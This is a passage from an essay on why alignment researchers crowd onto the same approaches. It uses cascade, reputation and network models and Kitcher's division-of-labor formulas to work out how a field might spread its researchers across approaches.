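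The mechanism should be strongest in people with the most to lose, which can be tested. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Kubik, Solomon and Hong, 1999) applied this idea to financial analysts by comparing their forecasts with how long they had been in the job. In alignment, one could similarly test whether researchers on short contracts stay closer to popular topics than those with secure posts, after allowing for differences in skill and training.

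### Communication

Simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman cast some doubt on the idea that researchers could avoid bad herds by sharing their evidence more fully. Weisberg (2010) summarises them in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*. In the simulations, groups of scientists try to work out which of two hypotheses is true. Some groups form a ring, in which each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. In other groups, everyone sees everyone's results.

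Over 10,000 runs of each arrangement, the scientists in a ring reached the truth more often than those in a fully connected group. When a fully connected group of ten did reach the truth, it got there about five times faster.

Sharing every result with everyone can lead a group to abandon the better method. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) describes scientists who choose between a method that works half the time and another that works slightly more often. In each round, they test only the method they currently think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and their neighbours'. Unlike in a cascade, they share their actual data. If early tests of the better method happen to go badly, a fully connected group may abandon it all at once, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. In a ring, where each scientist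 sees results from only two neighbours, the effect of those bad results takes longer to spread, so someone is more likely to keep testing the method.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in 2017 that less communication helps only in some conditions. The size of the experiments might matter. Suppose the better method works 60% of the time and the other 50%. In ten trials, the better method has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. In a hundred trials, its chance of succeeding fewer than fifty times is under 2%. A group that learns from large experiments is therefore unlikely to abandon a good method through bad luck, so it can let everyone share results and learn faster. Alignment researchers rarely have a hundred clean trials of an approach, but nobody has measured whether their field resembles the conditions in which less communication helps. Talking less would also make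 it harder for them to notice that their projects share an assumption.

Weatherall and O'Connor added a wish to fit in. The scientists in their simulations still share data, but each gets a bonus, k, for every neighbour who uses the same method and pays the same amount for every neighbour who doesn't. The value that a scientist expects from method A becomes

expected success rate of A + k × (neighbours using A − neighbours using B)

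Suppose k is 0.02, and a scientist has five neighbours on A and one on B. A gains 0.08 and B loses 0.08, so the scientist will work on A even if they expect B to succeed more often, unless the difference is at least 16 percentage points.

In general, this preference made the simulated communities worse at reaching an accurate consensus, and some groups split permanently into two camps. Weatherall and O'Connor compare it with the doctors who rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that hand washing prevented childbed fever, although they accept that other explanations are possible. Imitation can help when people start with good, independent information, because following the majority then pools that information. It helps less when a new idea is right but most people doubt it at first.

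### Shared AI tools

Researchers who never talk to each other may still get the same advice if they all ask the same AI. AI agents have already converged on a single training method when proposing fixes for alignment problems, and the ideas of people who rely on such agents could become similarly uniform. Two simulation studies in 2026 examined related causes of uniformity in science.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates communities of 100 research teams. Each team's strategy is a set of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. AI can advise on ten of the decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to run interviews with patients. A team can explore only some of the decisions on its own. In each round, it may copy a more successful neighbour,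 try changing one decision, or ask the AI. It adopts a change only if its results improve.

The first kind of AI advises every team to copy the ten AI-related decisions of whichever team is currently doing best. This reduced the variety of strategies during the search by 25% on average, compared with communities without AI. It still improved the final results when the two sets of decisions were largely separate problems and teams used the AI in moderation. When the two sets depended more on each other, the advice helped little at best and did harm if teams used it heavily, because a choice that suited the leading team often didn't suit the others. Teams that could explore most of the decisions by themselves often progressed faster at first with the AI, but ended up with worse results than without it.

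Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the AI copied a random team from the top tenth instead of always copying the best. This preserved the AI's benefits when it was used more heavily, but only on problems that were easy to divide. In the other, the AI told each team which single AI-related decision to change, given the rest of what the team was doing. This helped on a wider range of problems and, at low rates of use, kept as much variety as having no AI, or slightly more.

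The personalised AI is assumed to identify the change that would most improve a team's results, which is generous. Fazelpour and colleagues also tested a version that sometimes suggested a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But random mistakes differ from team to team, whereas an AI that is wrong about one point in alignment could give a hundred researchers individually tailored advice that all depends on the same error.

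Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated copying among scientists. In each of 2,301 simulations, 20 to 200 scientists ran experiments in an artificial world with some regular patterns and a lot of noise. They fitted small neural networks to their data as "theories", shared data, and sometimes adopted parts of one another's theories. Louis and Dubova measured how well each theory fitted the data the scientists had collected and how well it described the world itself, which the scientists couldn't see.

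The scientists consistently overrated their theories, even when they did no copying, and the error grew as the world became more complex. A stronger preference for copying theories that seemed successful made their predictions much more alike. It improved the worst theories but made the best ones worse, with almost no effect on average quality. In a field where one success is enough, the best work matters far more than the average, so the loss would outweigh the gain. When Louis and Dubova used an optimiser to find the habits that made theories *look* most successful, it consistently selected strong copying.

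Asking AI for more varied ideas will not necessarily reveal a shared assumption, because quite different proposals can rest on the same mistaken premise. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) had groups of five AI agents discuss a false claim, such as the idea that Napoleon was abnormally short, then gave them an authoritative correction. When a group's answers became too similar, the experimenter told each agent to find a different flaw in the consensus. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the share of groups that rejected the false claim by 17.7 percentage points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answers became more varied, but the groups were no more likely to reject the claim. In a sample of the Gemini answers that followed these instructions, 94% gave a new explanation that kept the false claim, compared with 24% for GPT-4o mini. Both models were well behind the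 best available in 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

### Why long shots keep their crowds

Any of these mechanisms does less harm if the field discovers its mistakes quickly. In the original cascade example, if private signals are right three times in four and there are no later public signals, the thousandth person is in the correct herd 81% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that this rises to 86% if, on average, one public signal appears for every thousand people, and to 98% if ten do. Each public signal is only as accurate as one person's private signal, so even rare and unreliable feedback helps a lot.

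Long shots provide less feedback than other projects because everyone expects them to fail. Suppose people give an assumption a 20% chance of being true. If each project based on it has a 10% chance of success when it is true, eight independent failures are enough to lower that estimate below 10%. If each project has only a 1% chance, it takes 81 failures. Researchers who see twenty of these projects fail and carry on may be reasoning correctly, but outsiders can't tell them apart from researchers who give the same explanation to protect their reputations.

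The failures may also take years to appear, and if everyone started at about the same time, they will appear together. Meanwhile, employers have to judge researchers by their papers, their results on current models and their colleagues' opinions of them. In Louis and Dubova's simulations, apparent success was a poor guide to real success, especially in complicated worlds. A crowd working on a long shot can therefore produce plenty of work that looks good without learning whether its main assumption is true. Testing the assumption directly is much quicker when possible, as it was with sparse autoencoders.

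### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about who joins a crowd and what makes them leave.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Evidence from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence on evidence | People who judge separately choose the same project | Wentworth's account of three researchers |
| Information cascade | Many people change direction after modest public news | No direct test |
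| Reputation | People with insecure careers stay closest to the crowd | No direct test |
| Full communication | Closely connected groups abandon ideas after a little bad luck | Simulations only |
| Wish to conform | People privately prefer a different project from their own | No direct test |
| Shared AI tools | People who use the same tool propose similar projects | Observed in AI agents, but not in people who use them |

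Crowding is well documented in alignment, but most of its proposed causes are known only from models or from other fields. The move away from sparse autoencoders after negative results fits a cascade, because many researchers left soon after public news. It fits convergence on evidence just as well, since the results were good reasons to leave. It could also fit a reputational explanation, because Google DeepMind's announcement would have made leaving respectable for everyone else.

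Several explanations may be true at once. A few researchers might choose an approach on good evidence, newcomers might infer from their choice that it is promising, and the size of the resulting group might make it a safe place to work. The importance of each reason could change as the group grows, so the reasons its founders give may explain little about why later members joined.

A fairly cheap experiment would help separate the causes of crowding. Before new researchers learn which topics have jobs and senior supporters, they could read the main arguments for several approaches and privately write down which they would choose. If these choices were as concentrated as their later jobs, herding after they joined the field would explain little of the crowding. If the choices were much more varied, the experimenters could ask again after a year. Researchers who had joined the popular approach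 but still preferred another would be following the crowd against their own judgement, while those who had come to believe in it would have changed their minds, for good reasons or bad.

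## How should a field divide its researchers among approaches?

The right number of researchers can choose an approach for bad reasons, so their reasons don't show whether too many have chosen it. Judging that requires a standard for how a field should divide its researchers. Kitcher (1990) developed one in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* from a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule.

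Suppose a group of chemists wants to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, inspecting photographs to rule out possible structures, or they can guess and build tinker-toy models. They all agree that a chemist has a better chance with crystallography and, being rational, they all use it. They never find the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it.

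When scientists all pick the method that looks most promising, each may choose reasonably on the evidence they have, but together they leave the community with no hedge. Kitcher contrasts the resulting division of labor with the community optimum, the division that gives the community its best chance of reaching its goal. His historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to show that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than unanimous rejection, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

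### The best division

Kitcher describes each method with a return function, which gives its chance of success when n people work on it:

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's intrinsic prospects, meaning its chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. If k is 0.05, one person realises about 5% of the method's prospects and 14 people realise half. Each person adds about 95% as much as the one before. (The popular project in the example of the 100 researchers follows the same curve, with p = 0.2 and each person adding 90% as much.)

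Kitcher assumes that the two methods can never both succeed, so their chances simply add up. If n of N chemists use crystallography and the rest build models, the community's chance is

P = p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

At the best division, one more person is worth the same on either method. Setting the derivative of P to zero gives

p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n))

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

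n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose crystallography has prospects of 0.3 and model-building 0.1, with k = 0.05 and 100 chemists. Then n = (5 + 1.10) / 0.1 ≈ 61, so 61 chemists should use crystallography and 39 should build models. Their chance of success is 37.2%, compared with 29.8% if everyone uses crystallography.

With 20 chemists, the formula gives n ≈ 21, so all 20 should use crystallography. The table shows how the answer changes with the size of the field.

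| Chemists | Best division (crystallography, models) | Chance if all use crystallography | Chance with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20, 0 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 50 | 36, 14 | 27.5% | 30.1% |
| 100 | 61, 39 | 29.8% | 37.2% |
| 200 | 111, 89 | 30.0% | 39.8% |

The first 22 chemists should all choose crystallography. After that, crystallography is crowded enough that a newcomer adds slightly more by building models, and the two methods should grow at the same rate. Crystallography therefore keeps a lead of about 22 people however large the field becomes. In a very large field, nearly half the chemists should build models, even though that method is only a third as promising.

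The case for diversification depends on the size of the field. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, relates this to an older dispute in the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn thought normal scientific progress requires a community to unite behind one paradigm, while Imre Lakatos wanted rival research programmes to compete from as early as possible. In Kitcher's model, Kuhn's advice suits a field with too few researchers to exhaust its best method, and Lakatos's suits a larger one.

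Whether a field is small depends on the difficulty of the problem. Dividing is worthwhile only when kN is greater than ln p₁ − ln p₂, which is about 1.1 in this example. If k were 0.01, a hundred chemists would be too few. The alignment field has roughly 600 people, according to the 2025 count of organisations. With the example's prospects, that would be enough people to divide if each researcher realised 5% of an approach's potential, but not if each realised 0.1%. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth.

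A large enough field doesn't need to find the exact optimum. The 100 chemists can gain 7.4 percentage points, and they get about half of that by moving ten people to model-building and about four fifths by moving twenty. An equal split gives 36.7%, only half a point below the best possible. The field loses much more if it leaves an independent approach with nobody.

### Approaches that need a team

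The first few people on an approach may achieve very little. They might need to build tools, train one another or run experiments too big for one person. Kitcher represents this with an S-shaped return function, in which progress is slow at first, speeds up once a critical mass has gathered, and slows again as the approach becomes saturated. If M is the number of people at which an approach reaches its full prospects,

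p(n) = p(3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³) when n is less than M

and p(n) = p when n is M or more. Half of the full team realises half of the approach's prospects, but a tenth of the team realises less than 3%.

Suppose that each method needs 60 chemists to be fully staffed (M = 60). A field of 120 or more can fully staff both. With 100 chemists, the best division is 56 and 44, which fully staffs neither method but raises the chance of success from 30% to about 38%. With 60 or fewer, everyone should work on the better method. For example, 40 chemists who all use crystallography have a 22% chance of success, but the chance falls to 10% if 20 of them switch to model-building.

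Spreading out further makes this worse. Suppose there are 60 researchers and six equally good approaches, each of which needs 60 people and has a 10% chance of working. The researchers have a 10% chance of success if they all work on one approach, but only a 4.4% chance if ten work on each, even though the second portfolio looks much more varied.

The S-shaped curve also means that a few researchers leaving a crowded approach barely help. If 100 chemists all use crystallography, 40 of them are surplus. One who leaves to build models raises the community's chance of success by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If all 40 leave to build models, they raise it by 7.4 points, over 20 times as much per person.

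Alignment researchers might already be spread too thin. If the roughly 600 people counted across organisations were divided evenly among the 70 or so agendas in Arb Research's review, each agenda would have about nine. That could be plenty for a theoretical project but far too few for one that has to train large models. Several small teams that share an assumption can also share tools and results, so it makes more sense to ask how many assumptions the field can staff properly than how many agendas.

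### What the model takes for granted

Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. He says he does this only to simplify the algebra, and that the conclusions would be similar without the assumption. They are similar if the methods are independent. The best division of the 100 chemists is then about 64 and 36, with a 34.7% chance of success.

Dividing researchers between two methods can lower their chance of success if the methods share an assumption. Suppose both need a claim that has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, crystallography is certain to be workable, and model-building is workable a third of the time. Their prospects are still 30% and 10%, but model-building is now workable only when crystallography is too. The chemists do best if all 100 use crystallography, and a 61–39 division would lower their chance from 29.8% to 29.0%. In the original story, each method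 could work only when the other couldn't, which is the most favourable case for dividing researchers. An alignment field that applied the formula without checking what its approaches had in common could move researchers off its most promising approach without gaining any protection against that approach failing.

The chemists also know each method's chances. Uncertainty about p₁ and p₂ makes no difference by itself, because the field can use its average estimates. But Viola points out that scientists may all agree on the wrong answer and ignore a fruitful method. If model-building really had prospects of 30% and crystallography 10%, a community that put everyone on crystallography would have a 9.9% chance of success. If the same mistake instead led it to split 61–39, its chance would be 35.3%.

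Experts' rankings of approaches can be unstable even when a problem has enormous resources behind it. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes how the United States began the atomic bomb project with five ways of producing fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million. Their ranking by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. The other four methods all reached production.

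A fixed list of methods is harder to defend in a young field. *A Unified Model* takes up this problem: in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), new theories come from the same labour as work on existing ones, so if everyone develops existing theories, no new ones appear. The value of contributing to a theory rises with the number of people now working on it, A, because they can specialise, and falls with the number of contributions it has already received, P, because the best questions go first. For a newcomer the value is

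(A + 1)^α / (P + 1)

where α measures how much people gain from working on the same theory. Starting a new theory always has a value of 1. If ten people make one contribution each per round and α is 2, their theory is worth more than a fresh start for the first eleven rounds. After twelve, the two are equal. In simulations, this produces a cycle in which scientists gather on a theory, use it up and move on. The specific rule is invented, but the general point applies to alignment: a field that assigns everyone to the approaches on today's list has left nobody to extend the list.

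Kitcher also assumes that his chemists are equally able and free to switch methods. Viola objects that switching always takes time and effort, and concludes that the division of researchers depends heavily on how a field trains and recruits newcomers. If 100 chemists already use crystallography and can't switch, the next 78 recruits should all build models.

Finally, everyone in the model knows what everyone else is doing, as Weisberg notes. Scientists' ability to reach the optimum depends on this knowledge, although the optimum doesn't. *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) used computer simulations to relax several of the assumptions behind Kitcher's model and a related one. The models' predictions held up poorly, and under some conditions they were reversed. Full knowledge is an unrealistic assumption for alignment research, where estimates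 of the field's size differ by a factor of more than two.

### Parallel and sequential research

In the molecule story, the chemists divide themselves among approaches only once. A real field can also try approaches one after another, or start several and keep the best. RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied this choice in weapons development. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

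Scherer reworks an example that Nelson published in 1961, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes and continue with a good design if any of them reveals one.

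Nelson compared different numbers of simultaneous prototypes. Scherer added the option of testing one prototype, starting another only if the first is poor, and stopping at three.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Chance of an aircraft within 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | 40% |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | 64% |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | 78% |
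| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | 40% |

Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. The sequential plan is the cheapest but also the slowest. It is the best of the four plans only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. At Nelson's figure of $1 million a month, building three at once is best.

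When there is plenty of time, running projects in sequence takes much less effort than running them all at once. Scherer calculated the cheapest way to have a 95% chance of at least one success from projects that each have a 5% chance, with six periods available. His schedule starts 6 projects in the first period and, as long as none has succeeded, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following ones. That takes 60 projects in the worst case but about 23 on average. Someone with a single period would have to start about 60 at once. Working in sequence has a further advantage if researchers learn something from failures that improves the next attempt.

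In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) list three benefits of parallel work: it can provide better information for a later choice, keep options open, and hedge against a bad outcome. The first two are useful only if there will be time to choose again.

### When there may be no second round

Forecasts of how much time alignment researchers have differ by decades. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later median dates for artificial general intelligence, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).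 These medians are conditional on its arriving before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are therefore for different events, and OpenAI's is a goal for its own product.

Suppose it takes three years to find out whether an alignment approach works. OpenAI's target would leave time for less than one attempt, the Metaculus date for two, and the experts' median for seven or eight.

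The chemists in the example could all use crystallography in one round and all switch to model-building in the next, or they could divide 61–39 between the two methods from the start. If they get two rounds, both plans have a 39.7% chance of success. If they get only one, they have a 37.2% chance if they divide and a 29.8% chance if they all use crystallography. Dividing is at least as good in either case, so the chemists can choose it without first settling the forecasting dispute.

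Minimum team size complicates this. Suppose each method needs 60 people and there are only 60 chemists. With time for two rounds, they can all work on one method and then the other, which gives them a 40% chance of success. With time for only one round, a 30–30 split gives them a 20% chance, and putting everyone on crystallography gives them 30%. When time is short, a field should therefore pursue approaches in parallel only if it has enough people to staff them, and otherwise it has to choose one.

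Kitcher finds another case where urgency favours unity when he considers rival theories, exactly one of which is true. Their probabilities are q₁ and q₂. He gives a value of u₁ to everyone working on the true theory, −u₁ to everyone working on the false one, and a smaller value, u₂, to a divided community that settles which is true. If there are enough people for both theories, dividing is better when

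p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current difficulties. Suppose the theories are 55% and 45% likely, p is 0.5, and u₂ is half of u₁. Then 0.25 is greater than 0.1, and the community should divide. But if a divided community would finish so late that u₂ is only 15% of u₁, the left side falls to 0.075, and everyone should work on the likelier theory.

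A hedge in alignment research is useful only if it is ready in time, so slow projects such as debate and Scientist AI protect the field mainly if AI arrives late. Researchers on a quick project can move to a slower one if AI takes longer than they expected. But if a project needs fifteen years of consecutive work, someone has to start it well before anyone knows whether those years will be available.

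### Do competing teams choose projects that are too similar?

A field can have many separate teams and still have little variety in its research. Economists and sociologists have long noticed that several teams often make the same discovery independently. Some duplication is inevitable even among teams that don't follow one another. When Scherer simulated 100 random throws at a dartboard with 100 squares, about 36 landed on a square that an earlier throw had already hit. Duplication alone therefore doesn't show that teams choose badly.

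Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether competition makes research projects more similar than is good for society. In their model, two teams choose from a range of projects. The more similar their projects, the more likely the teams are to succeed or fail together, but an unusual project costs more or is less likely to succeed. Society benefits only from the best result, while the winning team gets the reward.

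In a simple version of the problem, Team B has a project with a 40% chance of success. Team A can copy it, in which case both teams succeed or fail together, or take an unrelated project with a 20% chance. A successful team wins a prize worth 1, and the teams share it if both succeed.

| Team A's choice | Team A's expected prize | Team B's expected prize | Chance of a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
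| Copy Team B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Take the unrelated project | 0.16 | 0.36 | 52% |

Team A does better by copying, although the unrelated project would raise the chance of a discovery by 12 percentage points. Most of the benefit would go to Team B, which would no longer have to share the prize every time it succeeded. Dasgupta and Maskin show that the same problem arises more generally. When a team chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed where the team fails, but the team gains nothing from this. They tentatively conclude that academics work on projects that are "far too similar".

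The conclusion depends on unusual projects having some disadvantage. If they were as cheap and promising as familiar ones, both teams and society would want the two projects to be as different as possible. This helps reconcile the result with Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986). *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* found that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation in itself. Dasgupta and Maskin also accept that society may do best with a single project when a large team is much more productive than two small ones, as with Kitcher's S-shaped curve.

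Less competition would not necessarily bring more variety. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that more intense competition among firms increases the variety of projects they develop, and that a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Two competing teams can choose approaches that are too similar and still cover a wider range than a single organisation would.

Alignment researchers seldom compete for patents, but a researcher who takes an unusual approach still benefits everyone working on the popular one, because the field no longer relies on that approach alone. In the example, Team A gives up 0.04 by taking the unrelated project and Team B gains 0.16, so Team A would choose that project if it cared about Team B's gains more than a quarter as much as its own.

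## Can individual researchers correct the crowding themselves?

Many alignment researchers care more about what the field achieves than about who achieves it, so they might spread out without anyone directing them. The chemists in Kitcher's example show how well this could work. Suppose that 100 of them arrive one at a time. Each can see how many people already use each method, and each joins the one where they will add more to the community's chance of success. If n people use crystallography and m build models, a newcomer only has to work out which of these is larger:

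0.3 × e^(−0.05n) or 0.1 × e^(−0.05m)

The first 22 chemists choose crystallography. After that the newcomers alternate, starting with model-building. Once the hundredth has chosen, 61 are working on crystallography and 39 on model-building, which is the best division for the community. Nobody had to plan this division, know it in advance or dislike risk.

Each person who joins a method adds less than the person before, so the largest contribution still available is always that of the next person to join one of the two methods. If 100 people in turn each join the method where they would add the most, they will together make the 100 largest contributions, which is the best possible division. The same is true if the two methods succeed or fail independently.

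This result can fail when approaches share assumptions. Suppose approach A has a 40% chance of being workable, and B and C have 35% each. In half of the cases where A is workable, B is too, and in the other half C is, but B and C are never both workable. Each approach needs only one researcher. If the first researcher chooses A, the second can add only 15 percentage points by choosing B or C, which gives the field a 55% chance. B and C together would have given it 70%. The first researcher can fix this by switching to whichever of B and C the second did not choose, so choosing in turn works better if people reconsider after others have chosen.

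### Starting an approach alone

The staircase argument fails when an approach needs a minimum team, because the first people to join then add less than those who join later. Suppose that crystallography works as before, but model-building follows the S-shaped curve and needs 60 people to reach its full prospects. A lone model-builder would add only 0.008 percentage points to the chance of success. Even the hundredth crystallographer adds 0.010, so all 100 chemists choose crystallography and have a 29.8% chance of success. If 51 of them built models instead, the chance would be 36.8%, but no chemist can improve it by switching alone.

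In this example, two chemists who leave together do slightly more good than harm, and a third then has a reason to follow them. But if model-building achieved nothing with fewer than ten people, ten would have to leave together to start it. Kitcher found a similar trap for scientists competing for a prize, and suggested that laboratories could help them out of it. When the director of a laboratory changes method, the graduate students have to change too, so enough people may move at once. Kitcher concluded that some "local autocracy" can make a scientific community more flexible.

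Researchers without a director would have to agree to move together. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination among people with shared aims, explains that some improvements require everybody to switch at once, and that people will switch only if each knows the others will too. For example, ten alignment researchers could each promise to join a new project if the other nine do. Such an agreement is much easier to reach among people who already know and trust one another.

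### What researchers would need to know

Kitcher's chemists can see exactly how many people use each method, but alignment researchers have only rough estimates. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 100 people work on monitoring chains of thought. Such a range can be too wide to act on. In the example of the 100 researchers, if ten people are on the popular project, a newcomer adds 0.0070 by joining them and 0.0043 by taking the unrelated project. If 100 people are on it, taking the unrelated project is thousands of times better. The published estimates are also by topic, so they don't show how many people depend on each assumption.

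The chances of success are even less certain, since they are mostly one person's judgement. Kitcher anticipated this objection and replied that exact probabilities idealise ordinary judgements that scientists do make, such as that too many people are using one method or that too few are using another to make progress. Such judgements may be enough when a field is badly crowded, since nobody needs precise figures to see that an unused method would benefit from a few researchers.

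### When everyone moves at once

Even accurate information can mislead people who all act on it at once. Suppose all 100 chemists are using crystallography when they read in a newsletter that nobody is building models. Each correctly calculates that switching alone would add about 47 times as much to the community's chance of success as it would take away. All 100 switch, and the community's chance falls from 29.8% to 9.9% because they are now all using the weaker method.

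80,000 Hours calls this reasoning a "single-player" mindset, because it treats everyone else's choices as fixed. Its own advice may once have had a similar effect. It used to recommend "flexible career capital", meaning skills and credentials useful in many jobs. This was reasonable advice for an individual reader, but a community also needs specialists, and 80,000 Hours now thinks the advice encouraged people to go into consulting and software engineering instead of becoming experts on particular problems.

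The chemists can solve the problem with a lottery. If each moves with a probability of 39%, about 39 of them will move, usually within five either way. Their average chance of success is then 37.1%, less than a tenth of a point below the optimum. If the others follow the rule, the two methods are about equally good places for one more person, so no one has a good reason to ignore the result of their draw.

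The probability doesn't have to be exact either, since anything from 20% to 60% gives the chemists at least a 35% chance. The newsletter could therefore do quite well by addressing its advice only to readers born between January and May. At 80%, however, the chemists would do slightly worse than if nobody had moved.

In practice, researchers rarely all switch topics at the same time, because they finish projects and change jobs at different times. This makes their choices closer to the case where the chemists chose one after another and reached the optimum. But a researcher who changes topic today may not publish anything on the new one for a year, and until then others may go on thinking it is neglected. Researchers could shorten this delay by announcing their plans when they make them.

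Disagreement also prevents researchers from all moving to the same approach at once. If they differ about how promising it is, the most optimistic will move first and the others can watch what they do. Kitcher similarly writes that when two theories have almost equal support, someone directing the whole community would prefer some scientists to be less clear-headed about which theory was ahead, so that they didn't all change sides together.

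### Who should move?

A lottery ignores differences in skill, and the field would do better if they were considered in choosing who moves. The person who would do best on the new approach isn't necessarily the best one to move. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains why with an example of two people, Carlie and Dave, who can each do research or outreach. The table shows how much good each would do in each job.

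| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If there is room for both in outreach, both should do it. If there is room for only one person in each job, Carlie should do outreach and Dave should do research, for a total of 8 units instead of the 6 they would produce the other way around. Research is Dave's comparative advantage, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and worse at it than at outreach, because he gives up only 3 units by doing it while she would give up 5.

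Comparative advantage applies fairly well to crowded alignment approaches, since returns diminish and people's skills vary. The researcher who should leave is the one whose contribution there is smallest relative to what they would add elsewhere. But 80,000 Hours warns that this reasoning works only if other people adjust their choices in response. In its example of two people choosing between outreach and research, Carlie should do research if Dave will do outreach regardless, because a second person in outreach would add nothing.

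Comparative advantage is also hard to judge, because it depends both on how good you are at something compared with other people and on how good everyone else would be at all of their other options. 80,000 Hours found this manageable when its co-founder Benjamin Todd and one other person were deciding who should run the organisation and who should earn money to fund it, because they could compare the two arrangements directly. For larger groups, it suggests asking the people hiring what the other candidates are good at and what they would do if they didn't get the job. It also warns against using friends for comparison, since a skill that is common among them may be rare in the wider community. The organisation describes these conclusions as research notes and says it is quite uncertain about many of them.

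A person who leaves work they are good at may do much worse work elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how crowded their current approach is. The following figures are for a typical crystallographer who is considering leaving after others have already switched to building models and are fully productive at it.

| Chemists who have already left | Least productive a new leaver can be and still help |
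|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 2% of a normal model-builder |
| 20 of 100 | 15% |
| 30 of 100 | 42% |
| 39 of 100 | About 100% |

When everyone is on one method, even a researcher who is bad at building models helps by switching to that work. As the split between methods approaches the optimum, only people who are as good at the new work as at the old should switch.

Most researchers don't change direction easily. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to funding for particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to work on something even slightly different. Switching may be easier in alignment, where many researchers need only computers and code, and where people who stopped working on sparse autoencoders could keep using their skills. But moving from interpretability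 to mathematical theory would be a bigger change. Newcomers can correct the crowding more easily because they have to learn something new anyway.

### Scientists who want credit

Kitcher considered whether selfish scientists would spread out across methods better than people who care only about the truth. He imagined a country where the chemists are "ruthless egoists" who want the prize for finding the molecule's structure. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so if n chemists use a method, each has a p(n)/n chance of winning.

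Suppose all 100 of these chemists start on crystallography. Each has a 0.30% chance of the prize, while a lone model-builder would have 0.49%. Some switch to building models, and the switching stops when 85 use crystallography and 15 build models, because everyone then has about a 0.35% chance. The community's chance of success is now 34.8%, compared with 29.8% for the truth-seekers, who all chose the more promising method. The chemists therefore achieve about two thirds of the possible gain by each seeking the prize.

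Egoists, who want the prize, respond to crowding less than people who want the field to succeed, so too many of them still choose the same method. The eighty-fifth crystallographer adds only 0.02 percentage points to the community's chance of success but gets as large a share of the prize as the first, mostly at the expense of the others on the method. This fits Dasgupta and Maskin's finding that competing teams choose projects that are too similar.

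Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, offers a related explanation of why science gives so much credit to the first person to make a discovery and so little to anyone close behind. He argues that this "priority rule" divides researchers among programmes in the way that most benefits society, and that it works especially well when a second success adds little. A second success does add little in the simplest alignment examples.

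Kitcher's contrast leaves out most of the people Shulman was advising, but Kitcher does describe them in a footnote, as "altruistically rational" scientists who would pursue a theory they considered inferior if this helped the community reach its goals. He thought this ideal even more bloodless than the picture of scientific rationality that historians and sociologists had already criticised. But it is close to how effective altruists say they want to choose their careers. If they can live up to it and choose one after another, they reach the optimum, unlike the egoists.

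Credit probably does not spread alignment researchers out as it does Kitcher's chemists. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, so the prize goes to the right person. But an alignment method might look successful on every available model and then fail on a more capable one. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) argues that even in ordinary science, the case for the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and it questions those assumptions using evidence about how science works in practice. If nobody can award a prize for solving alignment, credit will go to whatever looks like progress now.

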